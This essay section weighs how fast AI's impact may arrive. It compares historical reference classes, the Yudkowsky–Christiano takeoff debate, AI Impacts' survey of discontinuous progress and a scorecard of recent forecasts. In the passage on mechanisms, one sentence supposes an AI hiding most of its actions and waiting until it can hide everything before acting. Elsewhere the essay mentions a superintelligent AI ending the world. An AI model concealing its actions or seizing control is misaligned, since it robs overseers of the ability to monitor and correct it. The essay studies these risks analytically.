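The largest economic effects of general-purpose technologies came decades after the first practical versions. Steam's contribution to British growth peaked about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electric motors transformed American factories about 40 years after Edison's first power stations. If we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI's largest effect would come in about 2102 with steam's delay or 2062 with electricity's. If we count from 1956, when AI research got its name, those dates would be about 2036 and 1996.

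Narayanan and Kapoor use this class in "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could see far ahead. They expect AI to become far more advanced, and write that they do not know what comes after that. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss one reason to expect a slow pace. Developers of products such as self-driving cars need time to test them in real conditions and learn from the failures, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

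The second possible class is inventions with sharp thresholds, such as nuclear reactors and powered flight. If AI belongs in this class, weaker versions may have little effect for years, and then a small improvement may have a very large effect.

The rise of human intelligence suggests an even faster change. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' brain technology but less than 10 per cent of their effect on the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He adds that humans went from mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards.

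That comparison still needs a time scale. Ten thousand years is about 1/600 of the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, and 1/600 of the 70 years since 1956 is about six weeks. If we start instead from the first animal brains, roughly 500 million years ago, the same calculation gives about 12 hours. Yudkowsky converted the ten thousand years to a month, or possibly an hour.

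### Broad patterns or mechanisms

Hanson prefers to forecast from broad historical patterns, an approach often called the outside view. It helps because a record of similar cases includes the obstacles people met, even those nobody would have thought of, such as the need for many small insights that Engelbart's team ran into.

Hanson also asked why some past transitions were more unequal than others. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he lists factors that affect how far one competitor pulls ahead, such as how easily rivals can copy it, whether firms need one another's products, and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors in the later transitions, which he considers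 a good sign for the future.

Yudkowsky thought that animal brains, human brains, farming and industry were "the wrong list" of cases to compare, because farming set too low a standard. He asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier occasions when something really had taken over the world, and he did not count farming or industry as either of them. More data about farming would not have resolved this, because the dispute was about whether farming belonged on the list.

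Yudkowsky prefers to reason from mechanism, or how a process turns inputs into results. For AI, he asks how much ability additional research or computing power produces, and what that ability can then achieve. At either step, the results may not be proportional to the inputs. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, broke the trend in Go performance with few new ideas by Yudkowsky's count. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely speeds up its release if approval takes months.

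The problem with this approach is that nobody has measured most of these relationships for AI, and a clever person can invent a plausible mechanism for almost any outcome. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", which left almost nothing to check in the meantime.

### The first nuclear pile and the Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky's examples reply to Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff, which relies on slightly worse versions of a technology coming first. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier versions usually exist but denies that they have nearly as much effect. The first nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite that physicists built in Chicago in 1942, could sustain a chain reaction. An almost critical pile had existed an hour earlier but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their powered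 Flyer of 1903, but these were not slightly slower versions of it.

The pile follows the same mathematics as the feedback loops described earlier. Its multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If a burst of a million neutrons enters a pile with a factor of 0.999, about 45 are left after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, there are about 22 billion. Yudkowsky uses this difference to argue that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself does not have to come years before one that is great at it.

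However, the pile's growth is abrupt partly because each neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. If each generation were a three-month training run, doubling would take 173 years. A sudden change in AI would therefore require a large jump in the factor or much shorter generations.

Christiano replied that important technologies usually come after weaker versions that are already useful. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could probably have done so in a month, and the process would have started then. He expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the time it matched their pace, perhaps doubling progress over a year, then six months, then three. His one exception was a case in which people refuse to use AI for AI research and then suddenly change their minds.

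He also questions the chimpanzee example. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness in science or engineering, and abilities that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. AI companies try to make each model as useful as possible, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that what evolution selected for does not matter, because humans show that a small addition to a brain can produce a huge range of new abilities, and AI researchers might find a similar addition. This is a good argument that such a jump is possible, but it is little help in estimating how likely AI research is to make one.

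Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Christiano's pattern, but how abrupt the change looks depends on the measure. By weight, the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, whereas a thousand years of earlier progress had raised the power of explosives only from about half that of TNT to twice. The change in energy for the money was much smaller. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that during the Second World War a nuclear bomb cost about as much to make as conventional explosives with the same energy. But one aeroplane could carry a nuclear bomb and could not carry thousands of tons of TNT, so the similar cost does not show that the military change was gradual.

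### A survey of sudden jumps

AI Impacts (2015) tried to find out how common such jumps are. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking friends and readers, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). It eventually examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs.

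The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. A jump of more than 100 years counted as large. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

Ten events met both standards: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one such event.

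This is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They also had to judge which trend each event departed from. For example, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates like the earlier data.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also gives two very different base rates for large, robust jumps. A trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any year, or about 1 per cent over a decade, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress in the average trend. If AI is about to go through centuries' worth of ordinary progress in a few years, the rate per year is the wrong one to use.

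Jumps were most common in features that were not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than earlier ships but lost money for years, and the Paris Gun had a far longer range than earlier guns but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a large jump. This supports Christiano's claim that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest.

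Early aeroplanes show how a smooth trend in one measure can cause a jump in another. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, nobody would have counted it as a discontinuity. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were much faster. The first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump of roughly 350 years of progress at the previous rate. Airspeed records had no jump of more than ten years until 1956.

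Yudkowsky and Christiano can therefore both be right about the same technology. Grace notes that someone watching the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused. Such a prediction requires knowing which threshold matters, and for AI nobody knows whether there is one or where it is.

The survey found no jump of more than ten years' progress in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a contest in 2012. But measuring jumps in years makes them hard to detect in a fast-moving field. If an ability doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizons did until 2025, even a sudden 100,000-fold improvement would equal less than ten years of progress.

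### How recent forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

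Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is more favourable to forecasters. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 in the survey it examined were mostly close. The main exception was Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, on which models scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. The table combines results from both sources.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
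|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (survey median) | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (median of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
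| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | None yet | None yet |

Todd made his 32 per cent forecast in August 2025, and models passed it within months. He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Deciding which recent years the next ones would resemble was a small reference-class problem.

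*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, was one of the most aggressive forecasts and also one of the more accurate. It describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

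These results are not fully independent, since faster-than-expected AI progress could make many forecasts too low at once. They also cover only eighteen months. A longer record would include forecasts that were much too optimistic, such as those for self-driving cars in the late 2010s.

Forecasts of modest near-term gains from AI have a mixed record. Crawford expected a transition lasting decades, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Crawford's 2024 description of AI's abilities was soon out of date, and AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. But AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment, which is consistent with both views.

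It is too early to count this as a success for Cowen's forecast. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the economy about 22 per cent larger after forty years, but only about 1 per cent larger after two, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. Revenue is also inconclusive. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of one per cent of American output, and what customers pay for AI does not measure how much more they produce with it.

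### What would tell the classes apart

AI's lack of a large effect on GDP is weak evidence that general-purpose technologies are the right comparison, because Yudkowsky also predicted it. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep world output on its usual trend until a superintelligent AI abruptly ended the world.

The record on capability and revenue is more informative. Imperfect models have earned a lot of money and sped up research, which counts against the idea that AI must be almost useless until it crosses a threshold. In 2021, Christiano expected poor coding assistants to improve gradually and to speed up programming greatly before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding AI stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so the outcome did not refute a prediction of his. Useful early systems also do not rule out a later threshold, just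 as steady gains in airspeed did not prevent the jump of 1919.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one measurable disagreement, over whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, and wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. If AI causes such growth, that will be strong evidence for Christiano's view. If it does not, the bet will stay open because, as Christiano pointed out, Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended.
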